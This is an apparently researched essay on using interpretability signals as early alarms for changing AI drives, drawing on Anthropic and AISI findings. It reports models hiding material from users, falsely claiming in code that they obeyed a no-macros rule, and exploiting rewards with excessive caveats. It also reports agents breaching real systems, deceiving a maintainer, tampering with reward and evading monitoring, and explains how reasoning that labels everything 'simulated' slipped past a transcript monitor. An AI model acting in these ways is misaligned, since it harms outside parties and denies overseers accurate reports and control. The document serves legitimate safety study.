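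The researchers also chose a set of features in advance and monitored them on transcripts from reinforcement learning. Features for evaluation awareness and deception showed no substantial increase over training, even though the model made more remarks about being tested. An alarm based on these features would have missed that change. The features themselves may not be at fault, because training transcripts contain different situations from safety tests. Even with suitable features, a developer can get a falsely reassuring result by monitoring them on text that lacks the relevant situations.

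One monitored feature represented "AI goal-directed behavior and instrumental convergence", which is close to the drives Omohundro described. It activated very often on a prompt that told the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. Anthropic uses such prompts to present reward hacking as acceptable in a particular training environment, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it to other bad behaviour. The feature may only have been responding to the prompt's subject, as a fraud feature does when a model reads suspicious invoices.

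### Concealment and role-play in Opus 4.5

The researchers learned more from behaviour they had already noticed. In a test, they gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results containing damaging stories about Anthropic, and it answered the user's question without mentioning the stories. The active features included ones for ignoring prompt injections, "holding back one's true thoughts" and fake explanations.

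Anthropic then found the same pattern in several reinforcement-learning transcripts. In one, the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capital letters and didn't mention it. The researchers think training against prompt injections taught the model to leave suspicious material out of its answers. They often want it to do this, but they hadn't wanted it to represent the omission as concealment from the user.

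To check this interpretation of the features, they had the model continue a document analysing the conversation about the search results. In 12 of 30 continuations, the model mentioned that the assistant's silence could be uncooperative or deceptive. This supports the interpretation, although the same model wrote both the analysis and the assistant's replies, and may have made the same mistakes in both.

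Leaving out suspicious material is closer to a drive than evaluation awareness is, because the tendency may extend across many tasks. The internal evidence helped the researchers understand the tendency and find other examples, but it didn't warn them before the behaviour appeared.

The same card shows how easily a deception monitor could give false alarms. The researchers tracked a feature for fraud and deception that is active on descriptions of scams, often ones in which somebody assumes a false identity. It was also active when users asked the model to play a human character, including in one completely harmless example. In another example, the feature became active on a request for empathetic, professional emails, before the instructions told the model to make people believe they were speaking to a real human.

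Smith and colleagues warned that researchers may mistake role-play for deception. Here the model's representations seem to connect the two. If a developer added more role-play to the training data, the average activity of this feature could rise without the model becoming any more willing to deceive. But Anthropic also raises the concern that training a model to play humans could strengthen its representations of deception. A benign explanation it offers is that the model considers whether a role is deceptive so that it can refuse if necessary. The feature's activity doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

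### Claude Opus 4.6: recognition without remarks

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating particular behaviours. Anthropic also audited the model using NLAs, which turn activations into readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

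The researchers took transcripts from seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, along with conversations from real use for comparison. From each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens in the model's responses and generated an explanation of the activations at each. They counted the model as aware of being tested if a grader found at least one explanation that clearly referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

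A transcript counts as aware if even one of its explanations is flagged, so rare errors add up. If the method wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000, it would count about 5% of ordinary transcripts as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰, with 50 explanations per transcript). On real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it counted two of 50 transcripts (4%) as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests.

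NLA explanations showed signs that the model recognised tests even where it hardly ever remarked on being tested. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an independent commentary, puts the rate of such signs at 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding problems. Some explanations named the benchmark. Recognising a well-known coding problem needn't make a model behave better, so the results on safety tests matter more for judging its drives. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, while the NLA text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

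Nobody can check these readings against the model's real beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the readings changed when the beliefs should change. They found fewer signs of recognition in real use than in tests, and fewer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Steering the model's evaluation awareness also moved the readings in the expected direction. These checks make it likely that the NLAs detect something about recognition, but they don't establish how often individual readings are right.

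NLAs also helped Anthropic find out why early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA explanations mentioned the other language well before the model began writing in it. They also suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The explanations helped with the diagnosis and gave a short warning of the switch within each answer, but the researchers again looked because they had already noticed the odd behaviour.

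When signs of deception appear within an answer can also help distinguish a plan from a reaction. When a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where it misreported the calculator's result. The researchers concluded that the model had detected the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traces the features that influence an answer, showed that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

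### From Mythos Preview to Sonnet 5

Anthropic moved towards regular monitoring with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it described in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of the system card, an automated process periodically sampled transcripts during post-training and monitored features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same site, lists learned features including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Repeated sampling could show when a feature starts to become more active, which comparing two checkpoints cannot. Anthropic used similar internal checks for Claude Opus 4.7 later that month.

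The Mythos Preview audit also produced evidence about something closer to a goal. In one training transcript, the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. The NLA text described this line as a way to mislead the grader, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 with a simpler task. A user asked for a random odd number, but an earlier instruction included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The researchers took the NLA's explanation, replaced mentions of reward with penalty, and turned both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between these activations increased odd answers more than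 steering in a random direction did. This is good evidence that the model represented which answers would earn a reward and used that to choose. However, the behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so it does not amount to a stable drive to earn reward.

Later models still recognized tests. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic measured more stated awareness of tests in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos, although results from the automated auditor Petri suggested the opposite. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 also didn't always say when it was aware of a test or reasoning about grades. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive. That makes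 an innocent mistake less likely, but the model could still have taken them for many reasons.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (late June 2026) describes a quicker check of evaluation awareness. The researchers read three directions at 300 tokens in each transcript, including the testing direction they had used for Sonnet 4.5, and averaged the highest score from each direction. They also asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic test. They then calculated an AUROC for how well each measure separated audit transcripts from real coding sessions.

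The probes and the model's own ratings both separated fully simulated conversations from real sessions, but they gave different results for more realistic audits. The probes couldn't tell real sessions apart from audits built from them, while the ratings did better. The ratings couldn't pick out invented scenarios that ran in a real coding environment. Part of the disagreement arose because a different model had written some of the real transcripts, which raised the probe scores and lowered the ratings. If a developer used only one measure, the choice of measure could therefore affect which tests they trusted.

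Sonnet 5 was about as aware of being tested as Mythos 5 according to the probes, but less aware according to its ratings. It mentioned being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts, which Anthropic calls a substantial increase, though the effects on behaviour seemed modest. We can't compare this 6% directly with the more than 80% for Sonnet 4.5, because that figure came from honeypots designed to tempt the model, while most of the Sonnet 5 audits were less extreme. Anthropic ran the check on the finished model, so it doesn't show when during training the awareness grew.

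### Evidence from one developer

All the results above come from Anthropic's models, and the company's own researchers chose the prompts and selected and interpreted the features. Anthropic has published findings that reflect badly on its models, so deliberate concealment seems less of a concern than ordinary selective attention. The AI Security Institute independently tested a version of Opus 4.5 for eight days, but the findings it shared covered the model's behaviour, not its features.

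OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published related research on internals, but neither of the studies discussed earlier was an audit of a model that the company was about to release. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with versions it had deliberately corrupted. Google DeepMind investigated why a model had disabled a shutdown script, but only once people had already seen the model do it.

Anthropic's audits are more realistic than the fine-tuning experiments, but they can't show how often an audit misses a new drive, because nobody knows beforehand whether the model has one. A developer could estimate the miss rate by planting a subtle tendency in a copy of the model during its normal post-training, then having auditors examine the copy without being told what was planted. It could also ask an outside team to choose which features to examine before seeing the developer's list, to learn how much the findings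 depend on who chooses the features.

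## Investigations after AI agents breached real systems in 2026

During tests of hacking ability in 2026, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked outsiders' systems. Investigators later reviewed the records, and their findings help establish which signs came before the harm and whether anyone was monitoring them.

### How the breaches came to light

In these tests, a model runs without the safeguards that developers put on released models and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented company's network. On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents. In each, the prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

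| Model | What happened | Earlier sign in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Released malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | Wrote that the internet seemed real, about 1,300 actions before the release |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Debated at length whether the internet was real, until about 140 actions before the attacks |
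| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and deleted a real company's user data | Called the target a real website, about 20 actions before it began copying |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system and read one person's details | Tried to abandon the task once it became impossible |

Nobody was reading these signs as they appeared. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search missed the Opus 4.6 run from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

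The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. The tests had begun three days earlier, with internet access deliberately turned on. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

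In all these cases, the first alert therefore came from the agents' behaviour, seen in network traffic or in transcripts that people searched later. Investigators read the activations only after they knew about the harm.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI has said that if its chain-of-thought monitor had been running, it would have raised an alert more than a day before the company's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. That would have been ample time to stop them. But OpenAI made this estimate after the breach, and the estimate doesn't include how many harmless runs the monitor would have interrupted.

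Anthropic ran its transcript monitor, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with a second filter, on the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, though. In the internal research model's case, the monitor caught the harm only because the model's written reasoning identified it.

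Another of Anthropic's tools, which blocks hacking requests from ordinary users, would have stopped every tested run within its first 7,000 tokens, before anything had gone wrong. It would have reacted to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so evaluators who want the exercise to continue can't use it as an alarm. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment. It reports that they reliably catch these behaviours, though it designed them with the incidents in mind.

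### Motivated reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic first treated the breaches mainly as operational failures. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), it accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation. By September it considered accepting those statements a mistake and named two problems with the models themselves. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The September assessment calls this biased reasoning. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

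The transcripts provide most of the evidence for motivated reasoning. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received, one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly said that it was seeing a real system after only 1% of its actions. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original had been told that it had no internet access and the copies lacked that context. The model's answers also changed with who it was told would read them, which is harder to excuse. When researchers paused the run and asked about real-world harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

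Soon after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model released the software, around action 1,400. Questioning the model early would have given a supervisor a clear warning, but its answers at the moment of harm would have been reassuring.

### What changed when researchers re-ran the models

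Investigators can test whether a detail affects what a model does by changing that detail and re-running the model from an earlier point. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those runs.

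A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. This effect of timing may help explain an apparent conflict with AISI's results. The Indian Express, in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, reports that the attack rate didn't fall when AISI edited a summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model may respond less to a fact in a summary than to a fresh warning, though the two experiments also used different tasks.

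In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in models from other developers. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

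The other models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real but treated access as permitted. It engaged with the target in about 69% of re-runs, in 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and in none when the operator prohibited it. The internal research model abandoned its task in every re-run in which its instructions allowed it to stop without penalty and its original target had just gone offline.

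### What the activations added

Anthropic looked for hidden doubts with NLAs and with a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. While Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the lens detected words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, versus 8.2% in a matched control. If the control represents a model with no hidden doubts, a detection at one token position would raise someone's confidence that the model had them from 50% to only about 59% (11.6 ÷ (11.6 + 8.2)).

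The NLA results are more striking but harder to interpret. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of these (19%) the NLA text indicated that the environment was real. In one example, the text described a real payment page. This might reflect an unstated belief that the model was on the real internet, or just mean that the page had loaded properly. To use such mismatches as an alarm, a developer would need to know how often the same text appears in exercises that really are simulated.

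The researchers also looked for signs of rationalisation, and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless. Anthropic points out that these answers argued for continuing, so the NLA may only have been summarising them. The internal research model provides a better comparison. In 210 answers it wrote that it wouldn't proceed against real targets but continued its task anyway, and ten of these showed stable signs of rationalisation. The researchers found no reliable sign in answers where it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped. The signal may therefore give few false alarms, but it would have missed 95% of the 210 cases.

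Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive on their own. They support the same interpretation as the model's inconsistent answers, but the transcripts and re-runs would lead to much the same conclusions without them.

### Whether a drive had changed

Recklessness fits the definition of a drive fairly well, since it appeared in several kinds of task, but it wasn't new. In simulated coding jobs that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 70% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also written in an April risk report that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles.

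In hacking exercises that simulated the incidents, however, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 21% to 39% for four earlier Claude models. Automated graders also scored motivated reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was worse than Mythos Preview's 2.4 but better than most older models.

The simplest explanation is an old drive to finish the assigned task, combined with greater ability and weaker restraint. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task. If that is right, these cases resemble the coding agent that learned to edit its tests while its goal stayed the same. Motivated reasoning looks more like an effect of this drive on the model's conclusions than a separate drive. The internal research model was ready to stop when it had permission, which supports this interpretation, since an agent with a drive to attack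 for its own sake would have had no reason to stop.

### Warnings during training

The clearest case of early warning in 2026 came in February, months before the July disclosures, when Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments (the tasks and scoring rules it was practising on).

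Developers saw a broad tendency forming in the model's writing and removed it before release, which is close to what advocates of early warning want. Anthropic also monitored internal features for reward hacking during Mythos Preview's post-training, but in its account of the rollback it credits only the written output.

A later warning had less effect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version more usable. Anthropic chose it and now calls the decision a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, the company returned to a checkpoint from midway through training, which averaged 5.2 for motivated reasoning. Training it further with more of these alignment tasks lowered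 the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

These checkpoints would be useful for testing internal monitoring because they share a starting point and are known to behave differently. Researchers could check whether model diffing distinguishes them on ordinary prompts, and whether it does so more clearly than the original alignment tests did.

Faulty training environments can themselves be a warning. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

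To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. The model then pursued high scores even when that meant causing harm. In simulations, it attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. It carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave as much in the simulations.

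This is the strongest evidence among these investigations that training can change a drive. It doesn't show whether an internal signal would have appeared before the behaviour changed, because the published comparisons are of behaviour. Repeating the training with frequent checkpoints could settle that.

### Why newer models behaved better

Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of the simulated hacking exercises and Claude Mythos 5.1 did in 33%, both far less often than Mythos 5. The models differed similarly in replays of AISI's incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

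XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had credited training in September, so AISI presumably gives more weight to awareness. The experiment with extra alignment tasks supports Anthropic's explanation, as does the fall in Opus 5's motivated-reasoning score from 4.4 to 1.7 during reinforcement learning. But all these scores come from simulations, where a model could have behaved better just because it recognised the test.

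Researchers could help to separate the explanations by suppressing the newer models' internal recognition of tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and repeating the exercise. If harmful actions stayed near 30%, that would suggest training explains the lower rate, whereas a rise towards Mythos 5's 82% would suggest the models behaved better because they recognised the test.

Researchers would need to find and suppress separately two beliefs that a model may form when it concludes that it is being tested. One is that someone is judging its conduct, which is a reason to behave well. The other is that nobody real can be hurt, which was the excuse for attacking in these incidents. If researchers suppressed a single direction that represented both beliefs, the opposing effects on behaviour could cancel out, and the lack of change would be misleading.

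Anthropic's more recent measurements don't yet do this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

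## What it takes to turn an internal signal into a usable alarm

Investigators read the activations of the models behind the 2026 breaches only after the harm was done. An early-warning monitor has to run all the time. Because nearly everything it examines will be normal, false alarms matter much more than you would expect from the usual accuracy figures.

### How many alarms would be true

When bad checkpoints are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose, for illustration, that one checkpoint in 1,000 is bad, and that a monitor catches 95% of bad checkpoints and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 checkpoints, it would flag 95 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 healthy ones, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms would be true. The seven-direction monitor that Nghiem and colleagues tested had roughly similar error rates on its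 main test, but nobody knows how often a real training run produces a bad checkpoint.

Writing the calculation in odds makes it easier to see what would help:

odds of a real problem after an alarm = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 95. Perfect detection would raise the ratio only to 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 950, and nearly half the alarms would then be true. A developer can also improve the starting odds by choosing what to check. If reviewers have found exploitable tasks in a run's training environments, perhaps one in 20 of its checkpoints is bad. In that case, 83% of alarms would be true even with the original ratio of 95.

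If a second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, an alarm from both would raise the 9% to 90%. Two probes that read the same layer and were trained on the same labelled examples will often make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence. A different kind of check, such as questioning the flagged checkpoint or searching for prompts on which it misbehaves, is less likely to repeat a probe's mistakes.

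The false-alarm rate is hard to establish. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of healthy checkpoints has about a 5% chance of flagging none in a set of 300, so 300 checkpoints without a false alarm are only modest evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally strong evidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checkpoints. The developer would also have to know that all of them were healthy, which raises the labelling problem again.

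An alarm with a 9% chance of being true can still be worth acting on. A response that would completely prevent the harm is worthwhile if the loss from the harm would be more than about 11.5 times the loss from responding. Two days of investigation could easily meet that test. Abandoning every flagged run would be harder to justify, because the developer would discard more than ten healthy runs for each bad one.

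### Monitoring millions of features at once

A sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features can produce far more false alarms by chance. Suppose each feature has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a false alarm at each check. On average, about two features will do so per check (2.1 million × 0.000001 = 2.1), which adds up to about 420 false alarms over a run with 200 checkpoints.

To expect only one false alarm in the whole run, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of one in 420 million for each feature. If a feature's ordinary variation followed a bell curve, the developer would only have to raise the threshold slightly, from about 4.8 standard deviations above the average to about 5.9. But many features are inactive on most text and strongly active on a little of it, so a single odd document among the test prompts can push one far above its average. No developer has enough healthy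 checkpoints to measure how high a feature rises once in 420 million readings. Features also tend to rise together. When a model learns a new programming language, hundreds of related features might cross their thresholds at one checkpoint and none at the next.

Monitoring a short list of features chosen in advance keeps the number of false alarms manageable. Twenty features with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 each would give a false alarm about once in 500 checks. But a short list can miss changes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5's preselected features hardly changed while its remarks about being tested became more frequent. A developer could let only the short list trigger an alarm and have researchers look through the rest of the dictionary for leads.

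### Detecting a slow drift

A drive that changes gradually may never produce one extraordinary reading. Factories have the same difficulty with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and in 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a rule for it, the cumulative sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is how far the reading at checkpoint t lies above its healthy average, measured in standard deviations. The rule subtracts an allowance k from each x(t), so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate, and adds the result to a running total S. S starts at zero and can't go below it. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

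In the invented series below, k is 0.5. The drive begins to change at checkpoint 7, and the first bad answer appears at checkpoint 13.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

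The change shows up in the sum but not in the individual readings, since the highest reading is 1.4 before the change and 1.5 after it. With h = 2, the alarm goes off at checkpoint 10, three checkpoints before the bad answer. Lowering h to 1 moves the alarm to checkpoint 8, five checkpoints before the bad answer, but also causes a false alarm at checkpoint 4. Raising h to 3.5 delays the alarm until one checkpoint before the bad answer.

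On longer runs, a higher threshold can be worth the added delay. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation for k = 0.5 and h = 4 gives one false alarm in about 340 healthy checkpoints and a delay of about eight checkpoints in detecting a rise of one standard deviation. With h = 5, false alarms are almost three times rarer, at one in about 940 healthy checkpoints, and the delay grows to about ten. A developer can accept two more checkpoints of delay if the internal signal precedes the behaviour by 20, but Nghiem and colleagues' monitor had a median lead of zero.

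Successive readings are also correlated, which the approximation does not account for. Each checkpoint starts from the one before it, so a harmless rise can persist for several checkpoints and push the sum over the threshold, h. Experimenters would therefore have to set h using complete healthy runs.

### When the baseline no longer applies

The rule compares every reading with a healthy average from earlier in training, which makes sense only while the feature keeps its meaning. Suppose the model learns something harmless that permanently raises the feature by 0.7 standard deviations. Ignoring random variation, S then grows by 0.2 at each checkpoint and passes a threshold of 2 at the eleventh, causing a false alarm. Now suppose a dangerous drive grows by a full standard deviation, but training has moved most of the concept into other directions, so the old feature rises by only 0.4. This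 is less than k, so S stays at zero throughout the run.

Updating the baseline as training proceeds creates a different blind spot, which is gradual change. If the developer compares each reading with the average of the previous five, a feature that rises by 0.1 standard deviations per checkpoint is always 0.3 above its baseline. After 100 checkpoints, it has risen by ten standard deviations without triggering an alarm.

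Features may not have a precise meaning. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) reports that different teams mapped the same model into features and got different results. It also says that a feature researchers labelled "God" might respond to anything awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Such a feature's average activity could change because of any of the things it responds to.

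A developer can guard against some of this by keeping a fixed set of labelled texts and checking at every checkpoint that the feature still separates them. Repeating the steering test would show whether the feature still affects behaviour the same way. These checks would catch a feature that had lost its old meaning, but they could miss a new distinction that the texts don't cover, such as the one between pleasing users and helping them. A second training run without the suspect data would show how far the feature moves for harmless reasons, but few developers would pay for one at the scale of a frontier model.

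### The laboratories' changes of direction

These calculations are valid only if the tools measure something close to what they are labelled as measuring. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training examples. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* reports that this was largely false, and that results were similarly poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The failure on unfamiliar data matters most for an alarm, because an alarm will have to recognise a drive in situations absent from its training data.

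The team also regrets how it measured progress. For months it tried to reduce the autoencoders' error in reconstructing activations, without knowing how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. It has since made this research a lower priority.

The team now starts from a task with a measurable result that relates to a safety goal, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, to explain why Gemini disabled the shutdown script, the researchers read its chain of thought, then tested their guess by stating in the prompt that shutdown took precedence. Gemini then always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. A developer could follow up many internal alarms with as little effort. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

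Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. He sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. An alarm can be useful without such understanding, just as a smoke detector is useful to someone who knows no chemistry, but the developer can't treat a silent monitor as proof that nothing has changed.

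Some researchers think the team gave up too much. One commenter on its post argued that people who choose research by its expected impact within ten years will miss the deepest discoveries, since Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics. The team partly agrees, but expects curiosity-driven work to attract more than enough researchers.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully understand neural networks, would put more effort into work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's priorities now include monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports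 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore come to depend on internal monitors before establishing how accurate they are.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He looked forward to a check-up for AI models, something like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to have interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. The date hasn't passed, but Lindsey still describes improving and evaluating internal monitors as urgent work, which suggests that a reliable check-up is some way off.

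In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, revived some of that hope by arguing that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron "poles" he examined had one main function. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* argues that if researchers really solved interpretability, developers could supervise models in use with a nearly perfect scan, but it also warns that Cammarata may be wrong about his result or its meaning. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but oversold, and points out that the apparent jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons being interpretable rests on figures that aren't comparable.

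If Cammarata is right, a monitor could read neurons directly instead of depending on a dictionary learned from one version of the model. But a neuron's function may change after a month of training, so the changing baseline would still be a problem.

### Whether internal evidence would persuade anyone

Even a true alarm has to convince the people who can stop a run. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals probably won't convince them by itself. He imagines a tool that reads a model's activations and predicts that a certain action would have terrible consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, but humans can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the prediction would lead to a strong response, such as withdrawing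 the model, even if the tool had extremely good theoretical and experimental support. He has the same doubt about a deception probe whose score rises when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. He thinks people will take strong action only if the evidence rests at least partly on behaviour that many of them can understand.

This is a serious problem for early warning, which has to come before the behaviour. For example, acting on the toxic persona feature when 5% of the data was bad would have meant stopping work on a model with a misalignment score of 0%.

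Greenblatt sees several ways around the problem. An internal signal can help researchers find behavioural evidence, such as a prompt that leads the model to do something plainly terrible. They would have to show that they hadn't pushed the model too hard, because enough effort may make any model look misaligned. Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of bad behaviour already observed, such as an attempt to sabotage research. If researchers can decode a model's reasoning, and the malign parts of that reasoning predict what the model does, the combination might be convincing.

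Other uses don't require convincing everyone. Employees who find the signal convincing could supervise the model differently, if doing so isn't too burdensome. Researchers could use a detector to compare ways of preventing misalignment. Training can produce models in which such detectors miss what developers built them to catch, so one reader of the post asked whether any detector could be robust enough for repeated use. Another reader took the argument as a challenge to interpretability researchers to explain their results well enough that a worrying probe score would alarm the right people.

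Developers' actions so far are consistent with Greenblatt's view. When Anthropic undid three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026, it attributed the decision to signs in the model's written output. This is weak support, though, because developers have had few internal alarms to act on, and nobody knows how many they would have ignored.

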